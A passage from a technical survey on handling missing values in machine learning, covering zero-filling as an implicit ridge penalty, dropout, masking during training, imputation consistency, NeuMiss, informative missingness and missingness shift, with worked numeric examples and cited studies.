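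In ordinary ridge regression, the researcher chooses λ, usually by testing several values on validation data. With zero-filling, the missingness rate and the scale of the features determine λ. Ayme and colleagues note that the best theoretical choice for ordinary ridge regression is usually of the order of $d/n$, for $d$ features and $n$ examples. With 100 features and 1,000 examples, that is 0.1, which corresponds to about 9% missing values. At 50% missing, the penalty is ten times as strong, and collecting more examples does not weaken it.

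The penalty also differs from a remedy for overfitting because it measures the error that missing values add, which the formula equates to a ridge penalty of a certain strength. $R_{\text{imp}}$ is the error on incomplete inputs, and the best linear model for those inputs can never be more accurate than the best one for complete inputs, so the formula does not show that missing values improve accuracy.

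### One signal in many features

Ayme and colleagues illustrate the result with $d$ identical features, each with a mean square of 1, and a target equal to the features' shared value. Half of the entries are missing. A model that puts a weight of 1 on a single feature predicts the target exactly when that feature is present and outputs zero otherwise, so its average squared error is 1/2.

Spreading the weight over all the features works much better, provided that the weights also grow to make up for the missing half. If every weight is $2/d$, the output has the right average and an error of $1/d$. This is close to the best possible for fixed weights. For a total weight of $s$, spread evenly, the error is

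$$\left(1 - \frac{s}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{4d}$$

which is smallest at $s = 2d/(d+1)$, where it equals $1/(d+1)$. The best total is slightly below 2 because the penalty shrinks it.

On complete inputs, the weights should sum to 1, so training on them does not push the sum any higher. Gradient descent from zero reaches this sum with equal weights. With these weights, the error on half-missing inputs is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{4d}$, which stays above 1/4 for any number of features $d$.

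| Weights | 1 feature | 10 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one feature | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Even, total 1 (clean-trained) | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.253 | 0.250 |
| Even, total 2 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Even, best total | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The remaining error is a bias, which averaging cannot remove. Each missing feature contributes zero instead of its share of the signal, so the output is on average ρ times what it should be. With many features, the clean-trained model's error is close to $(1-\rho)^2$ of the target's mean square, which is 1% when 10% of features are missing and 81% when 90% are missing.

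This differs from Gaussian noise. The averaging classifier described earlier, which predicts "yes" when its output exceeds 0.5, was almost never wrong under independent noise when the signal was 0.7. With half of its features set to zero, its output is about 0.35, so it is nearly always wrong. Filling those features with their means would instead move the output halfway towards its average over the training data.

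### Correcting for the number of observed features

If the missingness rate is known, dividing the observed values by ρ corrects the shrinkage. Dividing by the share of features present in each record is more precise. With identical features, this gives the exact answer whenever at least one is observed, so with half the values missing the error is only $2^{-d}$. For ten features, that is about 0.001, compared with 0.091 for the best fixed weights.

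Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, study the same problem in neural networks, where a zero-filled network's output depends on how many inputs are missing, which they call the variable sparsity problem. For a network without non-linear units or constant terms, they prove that the average output over random weights and inputs is proportional to the fraction of inputs observed. For networks with ReLUs and similar units, they prove only a lower bound on the average that depends on this fraction. Both results concern only the average output, which can stay at zero if the features are centred, even though each individual output still shrinks.

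They also found the problem in trained networks. One network predicted a patient's risk of dying in hospital. When they hid different numbers of one randomly chosen patient's test results, the predicted risk rose with the number left visible, although the data set showed no such trend. A film-recommendation network's predicted ratings also changed with the number of ratings it received from a user.

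Their correction, called sparsity normalisation, multiplies each input by $K$ and divides it by the number of observed features in that record. $K$ is the average number of observed features, which keeps the inputs at about their usual size. The correction largely removed the trend, but its effect on accuracy varied:

- On the largest set of film ratings, the typical error of one network fell from 0.886 to 0.846 rating points. A version of the network that took all the ratings of one film as its input, rather than all those of one user, improved by only 0.010.
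- On Korean health-insurance records, the correction gave the highest average score for all five diseases among 12 ways of handling the gaps. The gains over plain zero-filling were between 0.005 and 0.016 in AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it.
- On the hospital-death data, accuracy hardly changed.

Rescaling can also do harm, because it treats the observed features as substitutes for the missing ones. Suppose the features are centred and uncorrelated, and each contributes its own part of the target. The ridge formula then gives $u = \rho\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ are the best weights for complete inputs, so the best weights for zero-filled inputs are also $\theta^*$. When half the features are missing, these weights lose half of the variance they would otherwise explain. Doubling them increases the loss to all of that variance,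 which is no better than always predicting the average. Rescaling is also wrong if the number of tests a patient receives is a sign of illness.

The meaning of a zero also depends on the units. In *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026) tested trained traffic-forecasting networks by replacing the readings of randomly chosen sensors with raw zeros. The networks expect standardised inputs, so a raw zero becomes minus the mean divided by the standard deviation. If speeds average 60 miles per hour with a standard deviation of 10, a missing reading enters the network as −6, the value for stationary traffic. The networks that were most accurate with complete data often got worse fastest. Because the raw zeros were misleading rather than neutral, the test combines the effect of losing information with the effect of false readings.

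### Input dropout as an adaptive penalty

*Dropout* (2014), by Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, presents dropout as a way to stop units from adapting too closely to one another. The usual form of dropout includes the rescaling. During training, it sets each value to zero with probability $1-\rho$ and divides the surviving values by ρ, which keeps the average unchanged. Yi and colleagues point out that this is sparsity normalisation with the expected number of surviving units in place of the actual number.

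The division matters when the trained model is used on complete inputs. Training on 100 identical features with half of them missing and no rescaling gives a total weight of 1.98. On complete inputs, the output is nearly twice what it should be, and the squared error is 0.96. With the division during training, the total weight is 0.99 and the squared error on complete inputs is about 0.0001.

For linear regression, Wager and colleagues show that input dropout adds exactly this penalty to half the summed squared error:

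$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\sum_q\sum_i x_{q,i}^2\,w_i^2$$

where $x_{q,i}$ is feature $i$ of example $q$. The factor $(1-\rho)/\rho$ is the same as in the result for zero-filling. Each weight's penalty is proportional to its feature's mean square, so the features' units make no difference. Changing a height from metres to centimetres multiplies the feature by 100 and divides its weight by 100, which leaves the product the same. In ordinary ridge regression, the change of units would make the penalty on that weight 10,000 times smaller.

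In logistic regression, the predicted probability $p_q$ of each example enters the penalty as it does with Gaussian noise. To a second-order approximation, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\sum_q p_q(1-p_q)\sum_i x_{q,i}^2\,w_i^2$$

Wager and colleagues call this adaptive regularisation. A large weight adds little to the penalty if its feature is zero in most examples and the model is confident in the others. This suits document classification, where a word may be rare but informative. If "unwatchable" appears in 4 of 100 film reviews, its weight adds to the penalty only in those four, and only a little if the model is nearly certain that they are negative.

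A simulation by Wager and colleagues supports this explanation. They put all the useful information into 50 features, each active in 4% of examples, and added 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. They scaled the features to the same expected size so that scaling alone could not explain any advantage of dropout. With 75 training examples and the best settings for each method, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had an active useful feature, while an ordinary ridge penalty correctly classified 66%. Over all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%. The test inputs were complete, so this is a gain on clean data, and the problem was designed to suit dropout.

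The penalty does not depend on the targets, so it can be computed from unlabelled documents. Wager and colleagues used them to estimate the penalty more accurately, which consistently improved on ordinary dropout in their classification tasks. As with Gaussian noise, the second-order formula was less accurate for very confident predictions.

The exact penalty can differ greatly from a ridge penalty when the weights are large. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, prove that in linear classification it can stay bounded as the weights grow and can even fall as a single weight increases. Logistic regression with one feature, equal to 1, shows the first effect. With half of the inputs dropped, the noisy feature is 0 or 2, and the penalty for a weight $w$ is

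$$\tfrac12\left[\ln 2 + \ln(1 + e^{2w})\right] - \ln(1 + e^{w})$$

As $w$ grows, this approaches $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or about 0.35, while a ridge penalty grows without limit. Helmbold and Long also construct some data distributions on which dropout does better than ridge regression and others on which it does worse.

In deep networks, dropout may not act as a penalty. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that the added loss can be negative and can depend on the targets. Both effects occur even in a single ReLU that computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. If both inputs are 1, its clean output is 0. If each input is independently dropped with probability 1/2 and doubled otherwise, the output is 2 in one case out of four and 0 in the rest. Dropout then raises the average squared error from 0 to 1 for a target of 0, but lowers it from 4 to 3 for a target of 2.

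The effect of dropout also depends on network width. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) examines two-layer networks as the number of hidden units becomes very large. In this limit, a dropout penalty remains only if the training steps are very small and the expected number of active units does not grow with the network. Where the penalty is useful, the paper recommends adding it directly to the loss, which gives the same result in the limit without such small steps.

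Most of these results average over the masks. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that there had been little research on how the weights behave without this averaging, even for linear models.

### How redundancy limits the cost

The cost of zero-filling depends on how much the features overlap. Suppose that $d$ standardised features are all combinations of only $r$ underlying quantities, as dozens of body measurements might mostly reflect height and build. Statisticians say that the features' covariance matrix has rank $r$. If the $r$ quantities account for equal shares of the features' variation, Ayme and colleagues show that the extra error from missing values is at most

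$$\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,\frac{r}{d}\,V$$

where $V$ is the part of the target's mean square that the best linear model explains on complete inputs. The bound follows from the ridge formula. A ridge penalty of strength λ removes a share $\lambda/(\lambda + \mu)$ of the explained variance in a direction where the features have total variance μ. With $r$ equal directions, μ is $d/r$, so the share is less than $\lambda r/d$.

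The table gives the exact share for 100 features with equal mean squares, using the best weights for each missingness rate.

| Underlying quantities | 10% missing | 50% missing | 90% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 20 | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 100 (uncorrelated features) | 10% | 50% | 90% |

A model can lose half its inputs and keep nearly all its accuracy when the inputs are highly redundant, but without redundancy it loses explained variance in proportion to the fraction of values missing.

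Redundancy among most of the features does not prevent the extra error when the target depends on the others. Ayme and colleagues also analyse features that combine a few shared quantities with smaller independent parts. The extra error still falls towards zero as features are added if the target depends only on the shared quantities, but some of it remains if the target also depends on the independent parts.

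The features must also go missing separately. Blood tests run on the same tube cannot stand in for one another if the tube is dropped. Ayme and colleagues show that if each feature's missingness is correlated with that of at most $k - 1$ others, the equivalent ridge strength can be up to $k$ times as large as when features go missing independently. In the extreme case, 100 identical features that are always lost together are no better than one, and the error is again 1/2 when they are missing half the time.

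In simulations with 500 training examples, five underlying quantities and half of the values missing, Ayme and colleagues found zero-filling competitive with more elaborate methods. Iterative imputation, which predicts each missing value from the observed ones, was the most accurate but takes much more computation. They also compared two ways of fitting the weights to zero-filled data that contained independent parts. With many features, ridge regression with a tuned penalty was more accurate than a single pass of gradient descent, which relied only on the penalty from zero-filling, so zero-filling does not remove the need to tune a penalty for the task.

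A follow-up study, *Random features models* (Ayme, Boyer and colleagues, 2024), separates the error due to information lost with the missing values from the further error due to filling them with zero and using one set of weights. Each of the $d$ features is a random mixture of $p$ underlying quantities. When $d$ is much larger than $p$, the first error falls exponentially as $d$ grows, but the second falls only in proportion to $1/d$. The identical features show the same contrast, with an error of $2^{-d}$ for a model that uses the mask and $1/(d+1)$ for one that does not.

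Zero-filling also does well when there are very few features, because the observed features then reveal little about the missing ones and a cleverer method has little to gain. For example, ten random mixtures of 100 quantities are nearly uncorrelated. With 20% of the values missing, the study's bound limits the additional error from zero-filling to at most 8% of the error that the missing values cause anyway. Intermediate numbers of features are harder, because the features overlap enough to help estimate the missing values but not enough for simple averaging to work.

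### Masking features during training

Instead of correcting a clean-trained network, researchers can hide random features while it trains. The network then learns to work with gaps and, if it is flexible enough, can learn a different rule for each set of observed features. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, describe the training loss as a weighted sum of separate prediction tasks:

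$$\sum_m P(m)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}\big(f(x^{(m)}),\,t\big)\right]$$

Here $x^{(m)}$ is the input after mask $m$ has replaced some features with a placeholder, and $P(m)$ is how often training uses that mask. With enough data, for each set of observed features, the best network gives the right prediction averaged over the possible values of the missing ones. For the identical features, it would learn to average whichever are present. A linear model cannot do this, because it uses the same weight for a feature under every mask.

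The network has to be able to tell a placeholder from a real value. Nguyen and colleagues recommend −1 for a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, and 10 or −10 for an unbounded standardised feature. For whole images, extreme placeholders made training unstable, so they use an all-zero or average image, which a real image almost never matches.

They tested the method on simulated problems with nine features, up to three of them missing. Training with masks gave predictions closer to the best possible ones than training on complete data and filling the gaps afterwards, even when a separate model predicted the missing values. Unusual placeholder values generally worked better than averages.

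Masking during training may also improve predictions for complete records, but the evidence is weaker. In *SHIFT*, Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to use genetic measurements to rank cancer patients by expected survival. The network ignores missing features instead of filling them in. During training, the researchers hid a random share of each patient's features, up to a set maximum. They then tested the network on patients from other hospitals and studies. The score is the share of comparable patient pairs that the network ranks correctly, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

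| Largest share hidden in training | Brain tumours, US study | Brain tumours, German hospital | Lung cancer, complete records | Lung cancer, 89% of features missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.597 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 0.567 | 0.560 | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.567 | 0.602 | 0.570 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.559 | 0.512 | 0.542 |
| 100% | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.544 | 0.536 |

The records in the first three groups were complete, so any improvement there is a gain on clean data, which regularisation could produce. For brain tumours, every amount of masking helped. For lung cancer, masking up to half of the features changed little on complete records, and heavier masking was clearly harmful. Each group had only 93 to 138 patients, most of the scores are not far above chance, and Yavuz and colleagues did not test all the differences for statistical significance. On held-out patients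 from the original brain-tumour study, masking up to half of the features lowered the average score from 0.549 to 0.533.

The best amount of masking varies with the task. In *Masked Autoencoder Joint Learning for Robust Spitzoid Tumor Classification* (2025), a study of skin tumours, masking more features during training generally gave better results across several missingness rates. That network also learned to reconstruct the masked values, which may be why it benefited from heavier masking.

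A different problem arises when the training records have gaps but later records will be complete. The trained weights are then adapted to the wrong missingness rate, like the total weight of 1.98 in the earlier example. *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (Genans and Scornet, 2026) shows that, if features go missing independently, filling in the gaps generally biases each training step by an amount roughly proportional to the missingness rate. Better imputation reduces the bias, but the bias remains proportional to the rate unless the imputation recovers the missing values perfectly.

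Their solution is to delete more values. Suppose the correct gradient is 5, but it is 5.4 with 10% of the values missing and 5.8 after more are deleted to reach 20%. Twice the first result minus the second gives the correct value of 5. In general, this cancels the part of the bias that is proportional to the missing rate and leaves a smaller part that depends on the square of that rate. The corrected steps vary more from one example to the next, but the method improved the estimates for several kinds of regression model, including when combined with more elaborate imputation. It requires knowing how likely each feature is to be missing, and the theory covers only gaps that are completely random or depend in a known way on features that are always observed.

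## Why missing values are more than noise

Noise doesn't show which values are wrong, but missing values usually come with a mask that records which features are present, so a network can use a different rule for each combination of present features. The ridge result of Ayme and colleagues doesn't cover this, because it describes the best single set of weights for all masks. The mask can also help predict the answer, for example when doctors order a test only for patients who look ill.

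### A separate rule for each pattern of gaps

Suppose the target is $Y = X_1 + X_2$ and the two features are Gaussian, with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. When both features are present, weights of 1 and 1 predict the target exactly. When $X_2$ is missing for reasons unrelated to the data, the best estimate of $X_2$ is $0.8X_1$, so the best prediction of $Y$ is $1.8X_1$. A model that fills the gap with zero and keeps a weight of 1 on $X_1$ has an average squared error of 1. Raising the weight to 1.8 lowers the error to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, which is the part of $X_2$'s variance that $X_1$ cannot predict.

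No fixed pair of weights suits both cases. The table shows the best compromises when $X_1$ is always present and zeros replace the missing values of $X_2$.

| Model | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Error, X₂ present | Error, X₂ missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best fixed weights, 10% missing | 1.19 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Best fixed weights, 50% missing | 1.59 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
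| Best fixed weights, 90% missing | 1.77 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Weights that depend on the mask | 1 or 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |

Simply adding the mask to a linear model as another input does not help here. It lets the model add a constant to its prediction whenever $X_2$ is missing, but the right constant is zero. What has to change is the weight on $X_1$, which requires multiplying a feature by a mask entry. With $m_2 = 1$ when $X_2$ is present and 0 when it is missing, the best prediction is

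$$X_1 + m_2X_2 + 0.8\,(1 - m_2)\,X_1$$

For squared error, the best possible prediction in general is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_{\text{obs}}, m]$, the average target among examples with the same observed values and the same mask. With $d$ features there are up to $2^d$ masks, and each may need its own rule. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the target is linear and the features are Gaussian given the mask, the best predictor is a separate linear function for each mask, with $2^{d-1}(d+2)$ weights in total. That is 8 weights for two features, 6,144 for ten and over 11 million for twenty.

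If all $2^d$ patterns of missing values among $d$ features occur and the model fits each one separately, having only $n$ training examples adds error of at least order $2^d/n$. A linear model that takes the filled-in values and the mask as inputs has only $2d + 1$ weights, but part of its error remains however large the training set is. The best predictor for a pattern may also be nonlinear. For example, if the target is $X_1 + X_2$ and $X_2$ is roughly $e^{X_1}$, the best prediction when $X_2$ is missing is $X_1 + e^{X_1}$.

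### Filling the gaps before predicting

The most common approach is to fill the gaps and then apply an ordinary model. In the two-feature example, the target is linear, so this works perfectly if $0.8X_1$ replaces the missing $X_2$. Weights of 1 and 1 then give $1.8X_1$.

*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* gives an example in which replacing missing values with the mean leads to wrong predictions for a curved target. A single feature $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the target is $X^2$ plus random error, and half of the values of $X$ are missing at random. A model trained on complete records learns $x^2$. When a missing value is replaced with the mean, 0.5, the model predicts 0.25, but the average target for those records is 1/3. Multiple imputation solves this by filling the gap with many plausible values and averaging the predictions.

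A missing value behaves partly like noise. The discrepancy of 1/12 is the shift $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2y''$ that input noise causes on a curved function, with a second derivative of 2 and the variance of the missing value, 1/12, in place of σ². Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, derive bounds of the same form for many features. Filling each gap with its best estimate works well unless the target curves strongly in a direction in which the missing values are hard to predict.

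A model trained on records with filled gaps can do better, because it can learn to recognise the filled value. In the example, half of the training records have a value of exactly 0.5, and their average target is 1/3. A flexible enough model learns to output 1/3 at exactly 0.5 and $x^2$ everywhere else. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* proves that filling with a constant is consistent, meaning that the predictions become the best possible given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible learning method. The proof covers gaps that depend only on features that are always present.

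Missing values must be filled with the same constant in training and in use, or the model will not have learned that it marks a missing value. A truly continuous feature practically never equals that constant by chance. For other features, a placeholder outside the normal range, such as those Nguyen and colleagues used, prevents confusion with real measurements.

Le Morvan and colleagues extend the consistency result to almost all smooth ways of filling gaps and to all reasons for missingness, including MNAR. Their proof is geometric. With three features, records with one gap lie on a surface once filled, those with two lie on a curve, and those with three all become the same point. Two of these surfaces normally meet only along a curve, which contains a negligible share of the records, so a filled record's position reveals which values were missing.

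One exception to "almost every" is filling each of two features by copying the other. A value of 0.7 with the second feature missing and a value of 0.7 with the first missing then both become (0.7, 0.7). If the target is $2X_1 + X_2$ and the correlation is again 0.8, the right prediction is 1.96 in the first case and 1.82 in the second, but a model cannot give both because it receives the same input.

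Consistency also does not make the function easy to learn. The function in the example follows $x^2$ but jumps to 1/3 at a single point. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that such a jump is generally unavoidable even when each gap is filled with the best estimate, provided complete records can occur everywhere. An ordinary neural network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate the jump by changing very steeply near the filled value. A smoothness penalty discourages such steep changes, and input noise makes filled values harder to distinguish from nearby real ones.

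In practice, the jumps may matter little. In simulations with 50 features, half of the values missing and 100,000 training examples, an ordinary network came close to the best possible accuracy with exact conditional averages in place of the missing values.

### NeuMiss and the mask as a switch

Instead of learning $2^d$ unrelated rules, a network can share information between them. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2020), in *NeuMiss networks*, start from the exact answer for a linear target with weights β and Gaussian features with mean zero. If the gaps are MCAR or MAR, the best prediction is

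$$\beta_{\text{obs}}\cdot x_{\text{obs}} + \beta_{\text{mis}}\cdot\left(\Sigma_{\text{mis,obs}}\,\Sigma_{\text{obs}}^{-1}\,x_{\text{obs}}\right)$$

Here Σ is the features' covariance matrix, and the subscripts indicate the observed or missing features. The expression in brackets estimates the missing values from the observed ones. In the two-feature example, this estimate is $0.8X_1$, which gives the weight of 1.8.

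The difficult part is the inverse $\Sigma_{\text{obs}}^{-1}$, which is different for every mask. NeuMiss approximates it in repeated steps:

$$S_\ell = (I - \Sigma_{\text{obs}})\,S_{\ell-1} + I$$

For a single number such as 0.5, the steps start from 1 and give 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the inverse, 2. The method works for matrices if the features are scaled so that all the eigenvalues of Σ are below 1.

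Each step becomes a layer of the network. Between layers, the network multiplies its values by the mask, which resets the entries for missing features to zero. The same weight matrices can then work for every mask, so the number of weights grows with $d^2$ instead of $2^d$. Training adjusts these matrices directly, and the trained network needs fewer layers than the exact formula would.

Le Morvan and colleagues tested NeuMiss on simulated data with half of the values missing, and measured accuracy by R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. With 10 features and 100,000 examples, NeuMiss came within about one percentage point of the best possible score. With 50 features and 20,000 examples, it overfitted, and an ordinary network did slightly better. NeuMiss had a clear advantage over the other methods when a value's chance of being missing depended on the value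 itself.

An ordinary ReLU network that receives the mask can learn similar switches. For example, suppose that $X_1$ always lies between −10 and 10. The expression

$$\max(0,\,X_1 - 10m_2) - \max(0,\,-X_1 - 10m_2)$$

equals $X_1$ when $X_2$ is missing and zero when $X_2$ is present. Multiplied by 0.8, it is the correction that the two-feature example needs. Le Morvan and colleagues show that a single ReLU layer with the mask as input can reproduce a NeuMiss layer, apart from added constants. This helps to explain why the common practice of adding the mask to the inputs works.

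### Small gains from better imputation

If a flexible model can compensate for crude imputation, more accurate imputation should not improve its predictions much. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) tested this on 19 regression data sets after deleting 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. They combined four imputation methods, from simple averages to random forests, with three kinds of predictor.

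Improving the R² of the filled values typically raised the R² of the predictions by a tenth as much or less. For XGBoost, the most accurate predictor in the study, which is based on decision trees, the ratio was at most about 0.025. Raising the imputation R² by 0.3, roughly the difference between the best and worst methods at 50% missing, therefore raised its prediction R² by less than 0.01. Random gaps are a favourable case for imputation, and the benefit was even smaller in further experiments with MNAR gaps.

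Le Morvan and Varoquaux also gave the models missingness indicators, extra inputs equal to 1 when a feature is missing and 0 otherwise. These generally improved the predictions, even though the gaps were random and contained no information about the target. By contrast, Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022), in *The Missing Indicator Method*, prove that with enough data a linear model gives such indicators a weight of zero. The two results are compatible because a linear model can only use an indicator to add a constant, while a flexible model can use it to change how it treats the other inputs.

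The indicators helped because they showed which values were missing, not because the extra inputs acted as regularisation. Le Morvan and Varoquaux tested this by shuffling the indicators within each record, which kept the number of gaps but not their positions. The shuffled indicators made the two neural networks less accurate and did not change XGBoost's accuracy.

### Gaps that are evidence about the answer

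Van Ness and colleagues call missingness informative when the mask and the target are statistically related. This definition includes many cases in which the mask adds no information about the target beyond the observed values. In the clinic that tests cholesterol in everyone over 40, a missing test is a sign that the patient is younger and so has a lower risk of heart disease, but the record already contains the patient's age.

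*Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make the mask useless as evidence about the target. The probability that a value is missing must depend only on observed features, and it must not depend on the target once all the features are known.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives an example that violates the second condition. A model in an emergency department predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners, but a patient with a brain injury may be unable to say. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have such an injury, and that 60 of them and 90 of the others cannot report their medication. The injury rate is then 40% (60 of 150) among patients whose medication is missing and about 5% (40 of 850) among the rest. A recorded answer is therefore also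 informative, because patients who can answer are less likely to have a severe brain injury.

In this example, random masking during training would make a network underestimate the risk of injury for patients with a missing entry. If staff later completed all the training records from the patients' files and a program then hid entries at random, the network would learn a risk of 10% for patients with a gap, but the correct figure in use is 40%. If the training records kept their original gaps and the program hid another 150 entries at random, the injury rate among all the gaps would be about 22%. Marking the original and artificial gaps differently would let the network learn a separate risk for each.

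Catoire and colleagues separate two quantities that a model might aim to predict:

$$P(Y \mid x_{\text{obs}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \mid x_{\text{obs}}, m)$$

To predict either quantity, a model must know which features are present so that it can use the right rule for them. Only the second quantity also treats the presence or absence of a value as evidence. As long as the reasons for the gaps stay the same, predicting the second quantity is at least as accurate on average, and it is usually easier to learn. A model can estimate it whatever caused the gaps, because the training data always contain the observed values and their mask.

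The first quantity requires an assumption about the unrecorded values. If all the training outcomes are known, it is enough to assume that whether values are missing does not depend on what they are, given the outcome and the observed values. The brain-injury example meets this condition if, among patients with the same outcome, those who take blood thinners are as able to answer as those who do not.

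Catoire and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data with five causes of missingness. Separate models for each pattern and multiple imputation with indicators came very close to the best possible predictions of the second quantity in all five cases. Multiple imputation without indicators failed to reach either quantity in two of them.

With many features, indicators can also cause overfitting. Van Ness and colleagues therefore propose adding an indicator only if a statistical test finds that missingness in that feature is related to the target. This suits linear models, but it could also remove indicators that a flexible model would use to switch between prediction rules.

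### When the pattern of gaps changes

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, define missingness shift as a change in how values go missing while the features and the target keep the same joint distribution. In their example, an American healthcare provider's records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, although the true rate in the surrounding region was at least 75.7%. A new question on the intake form could sharply increase the recorded rate overnight without any change in the patients.

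Zhou and colleagues prove that the best predictor stays the same as the missingness rate changes, provided the model receives the mask and the gaps are random or depend only on features that are always present. In the two-feature example, the mask-dependent weights of 1 and 1.8 on $X_1$ are right at any missingness rate. Fixed weights fitted at 10% missing have an average error of 0.66 at 90% missing, compared with 0.32 for the mask-dependent weights. However, a network can learn the rule for a mask only if its training data include that mask or similar ones.

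In the vaccination records there is no mask, because "not vaccinated" and "not recorded" look the same. A model can then do worse than always guessing the average. Zhou and colleagues show this with a linear example, and the following numbers fit their formula:

$$X_2 = -3X_1 + e_2, \qquad Y = 3X_1 + X_2 + e_Y$$

The feature $X_1$ and the errors $e_2$ and $e_Y$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The target simplifies to $e_2 + e_Y$, so always guessing its average gives a mean squared error of 2. A model trained on complete data learns a weight of 3 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. If zero later replaces every value of $X_1$, the model outputs $X_2$ alone, and its mean squared error is 10.

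Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction for values that go unrecorded at random. Using it requires knowing only how much more or less often each feature is nonzero in the new data than in the old, not the missingness rates.

A model that receives the mask can still predict badly when the gaps are informative and their cause changes. Suppose the emergency department starts to import medication lists automatically, and the import fails for a random 10% of patients. The risk is now 10% with or without a gap, but a model trained on the old records still predicts 40% for patients with a gap and about 5% for everyone else. The table shows the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, assuming for simplicity that the medication does not affect the risk.

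| Model | Old recording practice | New recording practice |
|---|---|---|
| Treats gaps as evidence | 0.074 | 0.102 |
| Does not treat gaps as evidence | 0.090 | 0.090 |

With these numbers, treating missing values as evidence lowers the expected error only if the chance of such a change is below about 58%. Catoire and colleagues recommend deciding which quantity to predict before building the model. They warn that developers can cause a shift themselves if they take special care to collect complete data for a study but the same measurements will often be missing in routine use.

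Models can also depend in less obvious ways on which values are missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes decision trees trained to use a feature only where it is likely to be present. For example, if a clinic orders a certain test for all its older patients, such a tree can split on age first and use the test result only for those patients. The paper notes that accuracy may fall if such a rule changes, because the tree may then rely on a test that is missing.

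Mismatched gaps can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) examines method selection when the gaps in the validation data differ from those in the test data. For instance, a method that learns from informative gaps would gain no advantage from that ability on validation data with randomly deleted values, and validation data with the old gaps would not show how much a change in recording practice would hurt performance.

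## How robustness to missing values is tested as more values are removed

To test robustness to missing values, researchers start with complete data, delete a growing share of the values and record how far a model's score falls. Plotting the score against the share deleted, or missingness rate, gives a degradation curve. The curve's shape depends on the model, the data set, which values are deleted and how the gaps are filled, so two reasonable tests of the same model can give different results.

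### Choosing the data

Starting with complete data, a tester can measure the score with no values missing and then control how many values go missing and why. For example, *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) used only complete data sets from OpenML, a public collection.

Keeping only the complete rows of a data set with natural gaps can leave a small, unrepresentative sample for the test. If each of 20 features is missing independently in 20% of rows, the chance that a row is complete is $0.8^{20} = 0.0115$, so about 115 of 10,000 patients would remain. Unless the gaps are completely random, those patients are also unusual, since someone who had all 20 tests is probably sicker than average. The score at the start of the curve, before any values are removed, may then not apply to other patients.

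### Choosing which values to delete

The simplest method deletes each entry independently with the same probability, but values in real data are rarely missing this way. Testers can imitate gaps that depend on the missing value by deleting mostly high values, but they then have to check that they delete as many values as in the random test. *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (2026) compares a random test, which hides 30% of all available test values, with one that hides numerical values above the 70th percentile of their column and leaves categorical features such as occupation unchanged. If half the features are categorical, the second test hides only about 15% of the values, and a model could seem more robust to it for that reason alone.

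Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, remove whole features from the test data, as would happen if a type of sensor failed everywhere. Averaged over all the features that could fail, the expected accuracy is the same as when each row loses the same number of features at random. But a particular user faces a different risk, because a failed sensor affects every row at once. Suppose a model has ten features, and its accuracy falls by 0.20 without the most important one and by 0.01 without any other. The average fall is 0.029, about a seventh of what a user would see if the most important feature failed. Cheng and colleagues found that performance fell roughly in proportion to the importance of the removed features, measured by their correlation with the target.

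The choice of missingness rates can also hide a failure. A test that stops at 30% of values missing won't detect a sharp drop in the score at 50%, and a test with only two rates can't show whether the score falls steadily or suddenly.

### Gaps in training, in testing or in both

Deleting values only from the test data measures how well a model trained on complete data tolerates missing values. Deleting them only from the training data shows how much missing values interfere with learning. Deleting them from both simulates a system whose records are always incomplete.

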